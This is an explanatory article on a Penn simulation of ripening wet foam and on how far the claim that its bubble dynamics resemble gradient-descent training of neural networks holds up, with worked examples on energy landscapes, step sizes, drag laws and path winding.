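# Foam dynamics and deep learning: the University of Pennsylvania finding

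## What was reported, and the ideas needed to follow it

In November 2025, four engineers at the University of Pennsylvania published a simulation of wet foam, a material made of gas bubbles packed together in liquid. Such a foam holds its outward shape, but the simulated bubbles inside kept moving past one another because gas passes slowly from small bubbles to large ones and the packing shifts in response. The engineers think this motion resembles deep learning, the method developers use to train the many-layered neural networks behind current AI systems. During training, a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors. In the foam, the numbers that change are the bubbles' positions, and the quantity that tends to fall is the energy stored where bubbles press on one another.

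### The announcement and its wording

The simulation predates the comparison with deep learning. In January 2023 the group posted a first version as a preprint, *The emergence of soft-glassy mechanics in simulated foams* (Thirumalaiswamy, Riggleman and Crocker, 2023), which reported that a simple model of a ripening foam reproduces the odd mechanics that foams share with living cells and many complex fluids. Such mechanics are usually called "soft-glassy", a name associated with the theory that these materials, like window glass, are disordered solids whose parts have got stuck. The preprint already departed from that theory in places. Its main text does not mention neural networks and ends with hopes for materials science and biology.

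The title of Crocker's talk at an American Physical Society meeting in Minneapolis on 5 March 2024, *Ripening foams are not really analogous to glasses*, reversed the earlier one. Crocker, Thirumalaiswamy and Riggleman (2024) cited the same preprint but drew a blunter conclusion from the work. Over a wide range of drag, they argued, the foam moves continuously across a landscape "devoid of energy minima", so it has nothing to get stuck in. Their abstract doesn't mention deep learning either.

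The journal version, *Slow relaxation and landscape-driven dynamics in viscous ripening foams*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in November 2025, with a third title and a fourth author. Thirumalaiswamy, Rodríguez-Cruz and colleagues (2025) conclude in the abstract that these foams follow "a biased energy minimization pathway" through regions flatter and smoother than those occupied by well-annealed glasses, which have had time to settle into a low-energy state. Someone who works on neural networks would probably notice the word "flatter", but the authors do not make the connection to deep learning in the abstract.

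Penn Engineering published *Physics of Foam Strangely Resembles AI Training* on 14 January 2026. The article uses "resembles" in its opening paragraphs and "mirrors" a little later. It quotes Crocker, who finds it striking that foams and AI systems "appear to follow the same mathematical principles" and adds that the reason is still an open question. The later claims are less hedged. The writer concludes that "the same mathematics that explains why deep learning works" turned out to describe foams as well, and Crocker closes by treating it as settled that the mathematics of deep learning "accurately characterizes foams" and asking only why.

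Later accounts mostly kept the stronger wording. One ran under the headline *Scientists have found foam bubbles follow the same maths as AI*, and Digital Watch wrote in *Foam physics reveals unexpected parallels with AI learning* that the mathematics of AI training "also governs" the foam. Penn Engineering shares responsibility for this wording, since it had supplied sentences nearly as strong. In an invited 2026 talk, *The Distinctive Dynamics of Biological Networks and Foams Resemble Deep Learning*, Crocker extends the resemblance from foams to the protein mesh under the surface of animal cells.

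"The same mathematics" could mean three things, some much stronger than others. The first is that the bubbles in the model obey the equation of gradient descent, the basic procedure for training networks. The second is that foams and networks move in statistically similar ways, for instance that their paths wind to a similar degree, regardless of the underlying equations. The third is that foam learns. The closest Penn Engineering comes to this last claim is to suggest that learning, "in a broad mathematical sense", may be "a common organizing principle" of physical, biological and computational systems. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. For example, a marble sinking through honey to the bottom of a bowl closely follows the equation of gradient descent, but nobody would conclude that it learns.

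### Wet foam and ripening

A foam's behaviour depends mainly on the size of its bubbles and the amount of liquid between them. When there is very little liquid, the bubbles squash one another into many-sided cells with thin films for walls, as in the head on a beer that has stood for a while. When there is a lot of liquid, the bubbles float freely and the mixture pours. In a wet foam, which lies between these extremes, the bubbles are nearly round but still press on their neighbours. In the simulation by Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues, the bubbles fill 75% of the volume, just above the point at which such a packing jams and begins to resist a push.

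The resistance comes from surface tension, which pulls each bubble towards a sphere. Under a light squeeze, the bubbles flatten where they touch, then spring back when released. Under a harder squeeze, they slide past one another and the foam flows. For packed foams, *Foam coarsening under a steady shear* gives the natural scale of the stiffness as the surface tension divided by the bubble radius, so a foam with smaller bubbles is stiffer.

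Surface tension also makes the foam unstable. It compresses the gas inside each bubble, adding pressure that is inversely proportional to the bubble's radius. Gas therefore dissolves more readily into the liquid around a small bubble, diffuses through the liquid, and enters a larger one. As the small bubble shrinks, its pressure rises, so it shrinks faster until it vanishes. Physicists call this process ripening, or coarsening. It reduces the number of bubbles and increases their average size, and each shrinking bubble gives its neighbours less support.

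Without ripening, almost nothing would move an undisturbed foam. Heat jostles the atoms in a liquid, but bubbles are far too big to be moved this way. The energy scale of a bubble is about the surface tension times the radius squared, which for a bubble 50 micrometres in radius in soapy water is roughly ten billion times the thermal energy at room temperature.

### Configuration space and the energy landscape

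Take two bubbles of radius 1 that can move only along a line. Two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, fix where they are, so a single point on a sheet of graph paper with those two axes stands for the whole arrangement. The sheet is the configuration space of the pair. Now give every point on the sheet a height equal to the energy of that arrangement, and the result is an energy landscape. In the bubble model, a standard simulation that treats bubbles as soft spheres, two bubbles with radii *a*₁ and *a*₂ and centres a distance *r* apart store the energy

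*V* = (ε/2) · (1 − *r*/(*a*₁ + *a*₂))²

when *r* is smaller than *a*₁ + *a*₂, and no energy otherwise. The constant ε sets how hard the bubbles are to squash. The landscape is therefore level ground wherever the bubbles stand apart, with a ridge along the diagonal, where they overlap.

A valley appears when the bubbles don't have enough room. If the line is bent into a closed loop of length 3.6, it is too short for two bubbles of diameter 2, so they press on each other from both sides. The energy is lowest, at 0.01ε, when they sit exactly opposite each other, and it doubles if one shifts by 0.2. If both slide round the loop together, the energy does not change. The valley is therefore a long trough, steep across and flat along its length. High-dimensional landscapes also have steep and flat directions at the same point, but many more of each.

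Ripening changes the landscape itself. Suppose one of the two bubbles starts slightly smaller and loses gas to the other until their radii are 0.8 and 1.14, with the total volume unchanged. The pair now fits the loop a little better, and the floor of the trough drops from 0.01ε to about 0.005ε. In a crowded foam, the same process can tilt a valley floor or open a way out of the valley.

In three dimensions each bubble needs three coordinates, so the configuration space of *N* bubbles has 3*N* dimensions. Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues simulated about 1,000 bubbles, so their space had about 3,000. A landscape with that many dimensions can't be pictured, but the same terms apply: a minimum is a point from which every small move raises the energy, and a barrier is the energy the system would have to gain to get from one minimum to another. A 2021 conference talk on mayonnaise-like emulsions,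 *Exploring energy landscapes experimentally via hyper-dimensional tracking in a ripening emulsion*, likened the landscapes seen in simulations to the country around river canyons. One point in configuration space gives the positions of all the bubbles, so a boulder that rolls into a valley and stays there represents the entire foam, not each bubble as in Penn Engineering's comparison.

In the older picture, foam is a kind of glass. When a liquid cools into a glass, its atoms no longer have enough energy to cross the barriers between arrangements, so they stay in whatever disordered arrangement they had reached. Foams rearrange in sudden bursts separated by quiet spells, recover slowly after a strong disturbance, and have a stiffness that varies as a fixed power of the frequency at which they are shaken (power-law rheology). Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues note that these behaviors have long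 counted as evidence for glassy physics, both in foams and in the cytoskeleton, the scaffolding inside living cells.

Researchers already knew that ripening forces bubbles to rearrange, so the university's summary oversimplifies the older view when it says scientists thought of foam as "static". In the glass picture, ripening pushes the foam out of one valley and into the next. The disagreement is about whether valleys and barriers control the motion. Crocker told Penn Engineering that discrepancies with the theory began to appear nearly 20 years ago, before the group had the mathematics to describe them.

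### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, and computes an output that depends on the parameters. The loss measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. Every setting of the parameters has a loss, so one can treat the parameters as coordinates and the loss as a height, just as with bubble positions and energy. The resulting surface is called the loss landscape, and for a large network it has billions of dimensions.

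A formula with one parameter is enough to show how training works. Let the prediction be *y* = *wx*, and let there be two training examples: *x* = 1 should give 2, and *x* = 2 should give 3. No single *w* fits both. With the average squared error as the loss *L*, the slope of the landscape at *w* is 5*w* − 8, so the lowest point lies at *w* = 1.6. Gradient descent finds it by repeated small steps downhill:

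new *w* = old *w* − η × (slope of *L* at old *w*)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Starting at *w* = 0 with η = 0.1, the successive values of *w* are 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, and each step halves the distance to the bottom. With many parameters, the rule is the same, but the gradient replaces the slope. The gradient is a list of the slopes along every parameter axis, and the step goes in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

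Computing the gradient over all the training data at every step would be very slow, so developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random sample each time. Suppose each step in the example uses only one of the two data points. At *w* = 1.6 the full gradient is zero, so plain gradient descent would stop. But an SGD step based on the first data point moves *w* up to 1.68, and one based on the second moves it down to 1.52. These moves cancel on average, but each step still changes *w*, so with a fixed step size SGD keeps jittering around the bottom of the valley.

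In a landscape with many valleys and long level stretches, this noise can affect where training ends up. This matters because developers care more about generalisation, which is how well the network performs on data it was not trained on, than about its performance on the training examples. New data give a slightly different landscape. Suppose the valley floor moves sideways by a distance δ. A network at the bottom of the old valley is now a little way up the wall of the new one, and its loss has risen by about ½*k*δ², where *k* is the curvature of the valley. With δ = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 in a narrow valley of curvature 100 and by 0.005 in a wide valley of curvature 1. By this argument, a network should generalise better if training ends in a flat region, where the height changes little in most directions, though researchers still dispute how much of generalisation flatness explains.

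Riggleman, one of the paper's two senior authors, described the link between foams and deep learning to Penn Engineering. In training a network, "you don't actually want to push the system into the deepest possible valley", because a model that fits its training data too closely does badly on anything new. Riggleman said the model can generalise because it stays in "flatter parts of the landscape, where lots of solutions perform similarly well". When the group went back to the foam data with this in mind, they saw that the foam also stayed out of the deep valleys and kept reorganising within broad, flat regions. Crocker and colleagues had already described the foam's energy there as more typical of a fluid in equilibrium than of a glass.

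## Where the foam equation is gradient descent, and where it differs

At any instant, the bubbles in the model obey the equation of gradient descent, as one can check with pencil and paper. But gas exchange keeps changing the landscape they descend, and the foam has no counterpart to some important parts of training, such as random sampling and test data.

### From forces to a learning rate

The model needs an energy and a drag. The energy of two overlapping bubbles *i* and *j* is the *V* already given, (ε/2) · (1 − *r*/(*a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ))², and the total energy *U* is the sum over all such pairs. The slope of *V* gives the force, which pushes the two centres apart with strength ε(1 − *r*/(*a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ))/(*a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ). This force is proportional to the overlap, so each contact acts like a spring that can push but not pull. The energy in the model rises as the overlap to the power 2, which is close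 to the behaviour of real bubbles. Durian (1997) noted in *Bubble-Scale Model of Foam Mechanics* that detailed calculations of bubble shape in three dimensions give a power between 2.1 and 2.6, depending on how many neighbours a bubble has.

Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues chose a very simple drag: a force against the motion, equal to the damping factor ξ times the bubble's velocity. The model bubbles have no mass, so they can't coast, and push and drag have to balance at every instant:

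ξ · d**r**/d*t* = −∇*U*

Here **r** is the foam's position in configuration space, and ∇*U* is the gradient of the energy there. If the bubbles had mass, they would keep some of their velocity from one moment to the next, much as in gradient descent with momentum.

A computer can't follow continuous motion, so it moves the bubbles in short time steps d*t*. The 2023 preprint used the most basic way of doing this, the explicit Euler scheme: work out the forces at the present positions, then pretend that the velocities stay constant until the next step. This gives

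new **r** = old **r** − (d*t*/ξ) · ∇*U* at old **r**

which is the training rule with positions in place of parameters, energy in place of loss and d*t*/ξ in place of the learning rate η.

Each bubble responds only to the neighbours that press on it. Because *U* is a sum over pairs, those pushes also give the slope of the total energy with respect to the bubble's position, so no part of the foam has to calculate the gradient. Crocker builds on this point in the 2026 talk, placing foams in a class of "tunable matter" whose parts follow simple local rules and thereby carry out gradient descent on a global cost function. In a layered network, by contrast, the slope for a parameter near the input depends on everything between it and the output, so the computer has to work backwards through the layers to find it.

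For example, suppose two bubbles each have radius 1, their centres are 1.6 apart, and ε = 1. The overlap is a fifth of the sum of the radii, so the energy is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, and the bubbles repel each other with a force of 0.2/2 = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.1, each moves outwards by 0.01. The distance becomes 1.62 and the energy 0.01805. Based on the slope alone, the energy would drop by 0.1 × (0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.002. The actual drop is 0.00195, slightly less because the force weakens as the bubbles separate, while the Euler step holds it constant.

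### The same equation in other systems

Physicists call a system overdamped when drag overwhelms inertia. Any overdamped system with a potential energy and this kind of drag, including the marble in honey, obeys the same equation as the foam, so the equation's identity with gradient descent is not by itself the discovery.

Physicists who study soft spheres were also using the name "gradient descent" before Penn Engineering drew the comparison. *Gradient descent dynamics and the jamming transition in infinite dimensions* (2022) is about repulsive spheres that move this way. In *Jamming, relaxation, and memory in a structureless glass former* (2023), "gradient descent" is the procedure that lets a packing settle, and it uses the same balance of drag and force and the same step.

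*Introduction to the dynamics of disordered systems*, lecture notes by Folena, Manacorda and Zamponi (2022), treats soft spheres and neural networks as examples of the same kind of problem. Its formula for the spheres' energy matches the bubble model's up to a factor of two, except that all the spheres are the same size. Its equation for training is the foam equation with the loss in place of the energy and the drag set to 1.

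The notes also point out that the energy and the loss have similar structures. The energy is a sum over pairs of spheres, and each term is zero when the pair doesn't overlap. The loss is an average over training examples, and each term is small when the network gets that example right. Each term can be read as a constraint, and both systems have a threshold beyond which they can't satisfy every constraint. Spheres packed loosely enough can settle with no overlaps and zero energy, but beyond the jamming density they can't. A network can fit every example if it has enough parameters for the amount of data; otherwise some error remains.

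The simulated foam is on the crowded side of that threshold, while many large networks are on the other side, with more parameters than they need to fit their data. This difference matters when comparing flat regions. A network that can fit all its data may have large regions of its landscape at or near zero loss, but a jammed foam has no such regions at zero energy.

### A landscape that ripening keeps changing

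Ripening lowered the energy at the bottom of the trough for the two bubbles on the loop, but it can also raise the energy. If the pair from the worked example stays at distance 1.62 while both bubbles draw gas from the rest of the foam until their radii are 1.05, the energy rises from 0.018 to 0.026 and the force from 0.095 to about 0.109. Neither bubble has moved, so the foam is at the same point in configuration space, but the energy landscape has a different height and slope there.

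Under the preprint's ripening rule, gas passes directly between overlapping bubbles at a rate proportional to the area of overlap and to the difference between their inverse radii. Bubbles also exchange gas more weakly through the surrounding liquid, where those larger than average gain gas and smaller ones lose it. At each time step, the simulation updates the positions with the force rule and the radii with the ripening rule.

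Only the bubbles' positions follow gradient descent on *U*. Enlarging either bubble of an overlapping pair always raises that pair's energy, yet the large bubbles keep growing. (In a real foam, the transfer of gas to large bubbles lowers the surface energy by reducing the total surface area, but the model's *U* includes only the overlaps.) A small enough gradient step lowers *U*, but the ripening that accompanies it can raise *U* again. The entire simulation is therefore not gradient descent on *U*, even if the radii are treated as coordinates along with the positions.

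In ordinary training, by contrast, the loss landscape is fixed once the developer picks a training set. A network that learns from a stream of data whose character changes over time would be a closer match for a ripening foam. Even then, the network would normally keep all its parameters, whereas bubbles disappear. When a bubble disappears, the preprint's analysis of the path freezes that bubble's coordinates to keep the number of dimensions at 3*N*.

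The damping factor affects the foam's path only because the landscape moves. Measuring time in units of ξ removes the damping factor from the equation of motion and moves it to the ripening rule, where it multiplies the speed at which the radii change. On a fixed landscape, a foam with strong drag would follow the same path as a foam with weak drag, only more slowly. The strongly damped foam takes a different path because the landscape changes more in the time its bubbles take to respond.

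Physicists express this competition with the Deborah number, the time the foam takes to relax divided by the time ripening takes to change it. In the preprint it equals ξα₁/ε, where α₁ sets the rate of gas exchange between neighbours, and is typically between a thousandth and a millionth. By this measure, the landscape changes slowly compared with how fast a typical contact relaxes, but rearrangements that involve many bubbles can take much longer.

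### How large a step can be

Suppose the foam is close to the bottom of a valley, displaced by *u* in a direction with curvature λ. The slope there is λ*u*, so one Euler step turns *u* into

*u* − (d*t*/ξ) · λ*u* = (1 − λ d*t*/ξ) · *u*

If λ d*t*/ξ is below 1, the foam moves part of the way to the bottom. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots but lands closer than before. Above 2 it lands farther away, and the next step makes things worse. The most sharply curved direction, with curvature λmax, reaches this point first and sets the limit for all the others:

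d*t* ≤ 2ξ/λmax

With the learning rate η = d*t*/ξ, this becomes η ≤ 2/λmax, the textbook limit for gradient descent near a minimum.

For example, the valley for the two bubbles on a closed loop of length 3.6 is a trough with curvature 1 across it and 0 along it, so the learning rate can be at most 2. At a rate of 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the displacement across the trough. At 1.9, each step takes the pair to the other side of the trough, nine-tenths as far from the bottom as before. At 2.1, each jump is a tenth larger than the last, until the bubbles lose contact on one side of the loop. From then on, only one spring pushes at a time, and the pair settles into alternating forever between a separation about 0.22 too large and one about 0.22 too small. Large networks can also train close to their stability limit for long stretches, a regime known as the edge of stability.

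For the simulated foam, Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues report that λmax is usually around 1 to 10. A λmax of 10 limits the time step to ξ/5. At low drag they used half that limit, ξ/10, so the learning rate was 0.1 in all those runs. Lowering ξ from 0.01 to 0.001 left the ripening rule unchanged but raised the number of steps per unit of time from 1,000 to 10,000, which is why weak drag takes more computation to simulate. For ξ above 0.01 they kept the time step at 0.001, because the foam there is too far from mechanical balance for the derivation to hold strictly. At ξ = 0.1 this gives a learning rate of 0.01.

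Whether each step of the foam simulation is a gradient descent step depends on the numerical scheme. Durian avoided the explicit Euler scheme because it is unstable except at tiny time steps, and instead used one that averages the velocities at the beginning and end of each step. These are not gradient descent steps, although they approximate the same continuous path.

Physicists use discrete steps to approximate that continuous path. *Statistical physics of complex systems* (2024) notes in a footnote that no simulation can run gradient descent in truly continuous time, and the 2023 study of a structureless glass former limits each step so that no particle moves more than a set fraction of its diameter. A developer training a network has no underlying motion to reproduce, and can use larger steps to save computing time as long as training still works. Larger steps may also change what the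 network learns. Folena and colleagues list the effect of step size on generalisation among the questions that researchers ask about training.

Even a stable step can be too large to follow the continuous path to the right minimum. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, measured how often this happens for soft disks in two dimensions. They drew 10,000 random arrangements, used a very accurate solver to find the minimum that steepest descent reaches from each, and then tried faster methods from the same starting points. With more than about 64 disks, FIRE, a popular method that gives the particles artificial inertia, almost never reached the right minimum. Gradient descent with a step setting from earlier work failed in the same way beyond about 128 disks, and finer settings that were 98% accurate took far longer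 to run.

The difficulty comes from the spread of curvatures. At a learning rate of 0.1, a displacement along a direction with curvature 10 disappears in one step, while one along a direction with curvature 0.001 takes about 7,000 steps to halve. Packings near jamming have many such nearly flat directions.

For the foam, this matters less for averages, such as the energy, than for whether an individual foam ends up in the correct valley, which is a much stricter test. Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues checked their results against runs with smaller time steps and a second numerical scheme, which is reassuring about the averages. A slowly ripening foam may also be an easier case than a random arrangement, because it usually starts each step near the valley it has just left, and Suryadevara and colleagues found that the fast methods do well when they start very close to a minimum.

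The identity with gradient descent doesn't apply to the preprint's runs without drag. At ξ = 0 the equation of motion reduces to ∇*U* = 0, which describes a foam at rest but not how it gets there, so the group used the FIRE algorithm to move the bubbles to an energy minimum.

### No random samples and no test

The foam equation is deterministic. Because every contact pushes at every step, the positions and radii at one moment determine the foam's next state. SGD would correspond to a foam in which only a random subset of contacts pushed at each step.

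When the two bubbles on the loop are in balance, each has a push of 0.05 on each side and stays still. If each step counted only one of the two contacts, picked at random and doubled to keep the average force the same, a learning rate of 0.1 would move each bubble by 0.01 one way or the other. The pair would jitter around the bottom of the trough, as SGD does around the bottom of a loss valley.

Ripening also prevents the foam from coming to rest, but it is a poor stand-in for sampling noise. Sampling noise averages out at any given point of the landscape, while ripening keeps increasing the average bubble size, so the foam never returns to its earlier sizes. Crocker had to add random kicks separately to a toy model of gradient descent.

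The foam also has no equivalent of test data. Penn Engineering describes gradient descent as repeatedly nudging a system in the direction that "most improves its performance". A network's training loss is only a substitute for the performance that matters, which is generalisation to new data, whereas the foam's energy isn't a substitute for any other quantity.

Ripening might provide a counterpart, since it shifts the energy landscape much as new data shift the loss landscape. But a developer freezes a network's parameters before testing it, whereas the bubbles keep moving, and no later use of the foam depends on how high its energy was in the meantime. Riggleman's point about generalisation gives developers a reason to want a network to end up in a flat region, but it can't explain why a foam would be in one.

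### The drag law is a choice

That a single number can serve as the learning rate follows from the simple drag law, which the preprint adopts to save computing time. Every bubble, large or small, has the same ξ and drags against liquid at rest, no matter what its neighbours are doing. In Durian's fuller bubble model, the friction comes from the liquid films between bubbles, so it depends on how fast neighbours move relative to one another. Each neighbour *j* exerts a drag −*b*(**v**ᵢ − **v**ⱼ) on bubble *i*, where **v** is velocity and *b* is the strength of the friction. The velocity of one bubble then depends on the velocities of its neighbours, theirs depend on those of their own neighbours, and the computer has to solve for all of them together. Tewari, Schiemann and colleagues, in *Statistics of Shear-induced Rearrangements in a Model Foam*, wrote this as a matrix equation. Without outside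 forces it amounts to

*b* · **M** · d**r**/d*t* = −∇*U*

The matrix **M** has each bubble's number of touching neighbours on its diagonal and −1 for every touching pair. Solving for the velocities gives the simple model's equation with 1/ξ replaced by the inverse of *b***M**. An Euler step is then gradient descent with a matrix in place of the learning rate, which machine-learning researchers call preconditioned gradient descent. The energy still falls, but the step points in a different direction.

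Suppose three bubbles sit in a row. The left and middle bubbles repel each other with a force of 0.1, and the right one touches the middle one so lightly that it feels almost no push. Under the simple law with ξ = 1, the left and middle bubbles move apart at 0.1 each and the right one stays still. Under the fuller law with *b* = 1 and no overall drift, the left bubble moves at 0.067 and the other two move together in the opposite direction at 0.033. Friction carries the right bubble along even though its own slope is practically zero.

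The drag law can also determine how slow the slow directions are. Durian worked this out for a chain of beads joined by springs. If the beads drag only against the surrounding liquid, a ripple 100 beads long relaxes about a thousand times more slowly than a ripple two beads long. If they drag only against one another, ripples of every length relax at the same rate, because the matrix cancels the differences in curvature. The cancellation won't be as complete in a disordered packing, but the example makes it hard to attribute slow relaxation to the landscape alone.

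In his simulations, Durian replaced the average velocity of a bubble's neighbours with that of a smooth flow, because the full law requires inverting a large matrix at every step. In an undisturbed foam the smooth flow's velocity is zero, which leads to something close to the Penn group's law. The full law is still compatible with ripening, since *Coarsening and mechanics in the bubble model for wet foams* (2017) combined gas exchange with drag relative to the neighbours' average velocity.

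Baumgarten and Tighe (2017) explain in *Viscous forces and bulk viscoelasticity near jamming* that friction in real foams grows as roughly the two-thirds or one-half power of the relative velocity, depending on the surfactant, the soap-like substance that stabilises the films. Under a square-root law, doubling the force on a contact makes it slide four times as fast. The conversion from slope to speed then depends on the slope itself, so it can't be captured by a fixed learning rate or by a matrix that depends only on which bubbles touch.

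The drag law seems to affect some measurements of the foam's behaviour but not others. In slowly sheared two-dimensional foams, Tewari and colleagues found that the rate and sizes of rearrangements were the same with Durian's shortcut as with the neighbour-by-neighbour law. Baumgarten and Tighe found that the drag law did matter when they shook simulated packings at different frequencies. With one common law, the stiffness grew as the square root of the frequency over a middle range, while other laws changed the exponent or removed the pattern. In the preprint, Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues varied the strength of the drag but not its form, so their finding that the foam's power-law rheology hardly depends on damping may not apply to bubbles that drag one another along.

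## How simulated bubbles move as the foam ripens

Comparing foams with neural networks statistically requires measurements of how a foam moves. Most of the available measurements come from two versions of the bubble model that Crocker and Riggleman's group built at Penn, an early one without drag and a later one with it. In both, the foam's path through configuration space winds more than one might expect of a system that mostly moves toward lower energy.

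### The foam without drag

Hwang, Riggleman and Crocker presented the drag-free version in *Simulations of Soft Glassy Matter with Ripening* (2015). In each step, gas exchange changes the radii slightly, which upsets the balance of forces, and an energy minimiser (a routine that searches for a nearby low point in energy) then moves the bubbles until the forces balance again. Physicists call such a simulation quasi-static because it treats ripening as so slow that the bubbles always have time to settle, which means its Deborah number is effectively zero.

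In this model the bubbles rearranged in intermittent bursts, and preliminary results showed a stiffness that varied weakly with frequency. By 2016 the group had an explanation based on the landscape, in which the foam's downhill path through configuration space is fractal, meaning that it is equally winding at every scale over some range. *The origin of power-law rheology in foams*, a talk from that year, connects this path to the bubbles' motion and the foam's softening. Single bubbles super-diffuse, or spread out faster than in ordinary diffusion, because the foam as a whole follows a fractal path. As they move away, they stop holding their neighbours in place, so stress relaxes and the foam softens at low frequencies.

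The winding is surprising because the model is deterministic, so it must come from the shape of the landscape or from the way ripening changes that shape. The result later led the group to look for the same geometry in a real material. *Experimental observations of fractal landscape dynamics in a dense emulsion*, by Rodríguez-Cruz, Molaei and colleagues, describes that work.

One weakness of the drag-free model is that the minimiser determines the route between successive resting states. FIRE, the minimiser in the group's later drag-free runs, often ends in a different valley from steepest descent, so some of the winding might come from the method rather than the landscape. With drag, the equation of motion determines the whole route.

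### The foam with drag

For the 2023 preprint, Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues started each run with widely varied bubble radii, with a standard deviation of about 60% of the mean. They chose this distribution because a drag-free foam ends up with roughly the same one whatever sizes it starts with. After that, the distribution of radii relative to the mean stays the same, while the square of the mean radius grows in proportion to the foam's age.

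The ripening rule uses the constants α₁ = 0.05 for gas passing directly between neighbours and α₂ = 0.002 for gas passing through the liquid. Suppose a bubble of radius 0.5 overlaps one of radius 1, with their centres 1.4 apart, in a foam whose mean radius is 0.75. The overlap has a cross-section of about 0.2, so the small bubble loses gas to its neighbour at a rate of about 0.01. It loses gas through the liquid at about 0.0007, roughly fifteen times more slowly. The small bubble has a volume of 0.52, so if it had only that one neighbour, it would take roughly 50 units of time to vanish at this rate. It would vanish sooner than that because it loses gas faster as it shrinks.

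The group then varied the damping factor ξ while keeping the ripening constants fixed. This changes the Deborah number, ξα₁/ε. In units where ε is 1, a damping factor of 0.001 gives a Deborah number of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The Deborah number doesn't depend on bubble radius, so it stays constant during a run as the bubbles grow.

### Avalanches at low drag

At the lowest drag, the foam spends most of its time near the bottom of a shallow energy valley. Then it shifts abruptly to another valley nearby, and its energy drops. The foam can't cross the barrier between valleys, so it shifts only when ripening removes that barrier.

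A valley in one dimension shows how this happens. Let the energy be

*U* = *x*³/3 − *hx*

where *h* is a number that ripening slowly reduces. While *h* is positive, there is a minimum at *x* = √*h* and a barrier at *x* = −√*h*, and the barrier stands 4*h*^(3/2)/3 above the minimum. At *h* = 0.01 its height is 0.0013. When *h* has fallen to 0.0001, the height is a thousand times smaller, and at *h* = 0 the minimum and the top of the barrier merge and disappear. The system then slides down to the left until it meets another valley. In the foam, this slide can involve many bubbles, since each one that moves changes the forces on its neighbours and may set them moving too. Physicists call such a burst an avalanche.

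To detect avalanches, Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues recorded the fractional change in the foam's total energy per unit of time. They found large, abrupt changes at damping factors of 0.001 and below, and some sharp peaks up to about 0.01. The energy drops have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large drops are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. With more drag, the distribution comes closer to a bell curve. In a 2023 talk, *The emergence of soft-glassy dynamics in foams*, the group reported that the displacements of single bubbles are also heavy-tailed in runs with little or no drag. They described the motion in the drag-free foam as a Lévy flight, a random walk in which a few very long steps account for much of the distance travelled.

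The low-drag simulations use no minimiser, and the foam in them still moves in avalanches along a fractal path. This largely resolves the concern about the minimiser.

### Continuous motion at higher drag

With more drag, the bubbles move continuously instead of settling between rearrangements, and the foam stays at a higher average energy. Each bubble also has more contacts on average, a number that roughly measures how far the packing is from losing its rigidity. A packing of *N* bubbles has 3*N* coordinates, and since two bubbles share each contact, an average of *z* contacts per bubble makes *zN*/2 contacts. Holding every coordinate in place takes at least 3*N* contacts, so *z* has to be at least about 6. The average stays relatively close to 6 at low drag, but rises at high drag because the bubbles haven't had time to move apart and so overlap with more of their neighbours.

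In the preprint, the group describes the strongly damped foam as flying over the barriers. The phrase is a little misleading, since a massless bubble has no momentum to carry it over anything. What happens is closer to a failure to keep up. Suppose that ripening moves the floor of a valley sideways at a speed *v*, and that the valley has curvature λ. The foam follows at the same speed only if it trails far enough behind for the slope to overcome the drag, which happens at a distance

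*u* = ξ*v*/λ

from the floor. Its energy there is ξ²*v*²/(2λ) above the minimum, so twice the drag means four times the excess energy.

For bubbles of radius 1 that grow or shrink at a rate of about α₁, a reasonable guess for *v* is 0.05. With ξ = 0.01, the foam then trails by a negligible 0.0005 in a direction with curvature 1, but by 0.5, half a bubble radius, in a direction with curvature 0.001. By then it has probably left the small valley, and ripening may remove that valley before the foam reaches the bottom.

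This estimate also explains why drag changes the foam's behaviour at Deborah numbers around 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, even though relaxation takes about as long as ripening only when the Deborah number is near 1. In units of the bubble radius, and with ε = 1, the distance *u* is the Deborah number divided by λ. The foam therefore falls well behind in every direction whose curvature is comparable to the Deborah number or smaller, and a packing near jamming has many nearly flat directions.

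A similar change occurs when an outside force, rather than ripening, drives the foam. Tewari and colleagues, among others, sheared two-dimensional bubble models and saw avalanche-like rearrangements below a certain shear rate. Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues suggest that a Deborah number for shear, which replaces the ripening time with the shearing time, would explain those results. If so, the intermittent motion depends more on slow driving than on gas exchange itself.

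The group changed its description of the strongly damped foam after the preprint. In the preprint, the foam moves along a path next to a cluster of energy minima without reaching them. By the 2024 talk, Crocker and colleagues saw no minima there. In their account, the foam winds in much the same way whether or not there are minima to stop in, and the intermittent hops at the lowest drag are an addition to that motion.

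### How much the path winds

To measure the winding, the group took pairs of points along the foam's path in configuration space and compared the length of the path between them, Δ*s*, with the straight-line distance, Δ*R*. They found Δ*s* by adding up all the small moves between the two points. If the foam moves 3 units in one direction and then 4 at right angles to it, Δ*s* is 7 and Δ*R* is 5. On a graph of Δ*R*² against Δ*s* with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law appears as a straight line whose slope is the power.

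For a straight path, Δ*R* equals Δ*s*, so Δ*R*² grows as Δ*s*² and the slope is 2. In a random walk, where each step is independent of the one before, Δ*R*² grows in proportion to Δ*s* and the slope is 1. In the preprint, Thirumalaiswamy and colleagues pooled the points from four runs and found a slope of 1.38 at low drag over long distances.

The fractal dimension of the path is 2 divided by this slope, or about 1.45. It is the power that relates the length of the path to the distance covered:

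Δ*s* ∝ Δ*R*^1.45

A foam that ends up three times as far from its starting point has therefore travelled about five times as far along its path. On a Koch curve, a snowflake-like line made by repeatedly replacing each straight piece with four pieces a third as long, going three times the distance takes four times the length, which corresponds to a dimension of 1.26. On a random walk, which has a dimension of 2, it takes nine times the length. The foam's path is somewhat more winding than a Koch curve but much less winding than a random walk.

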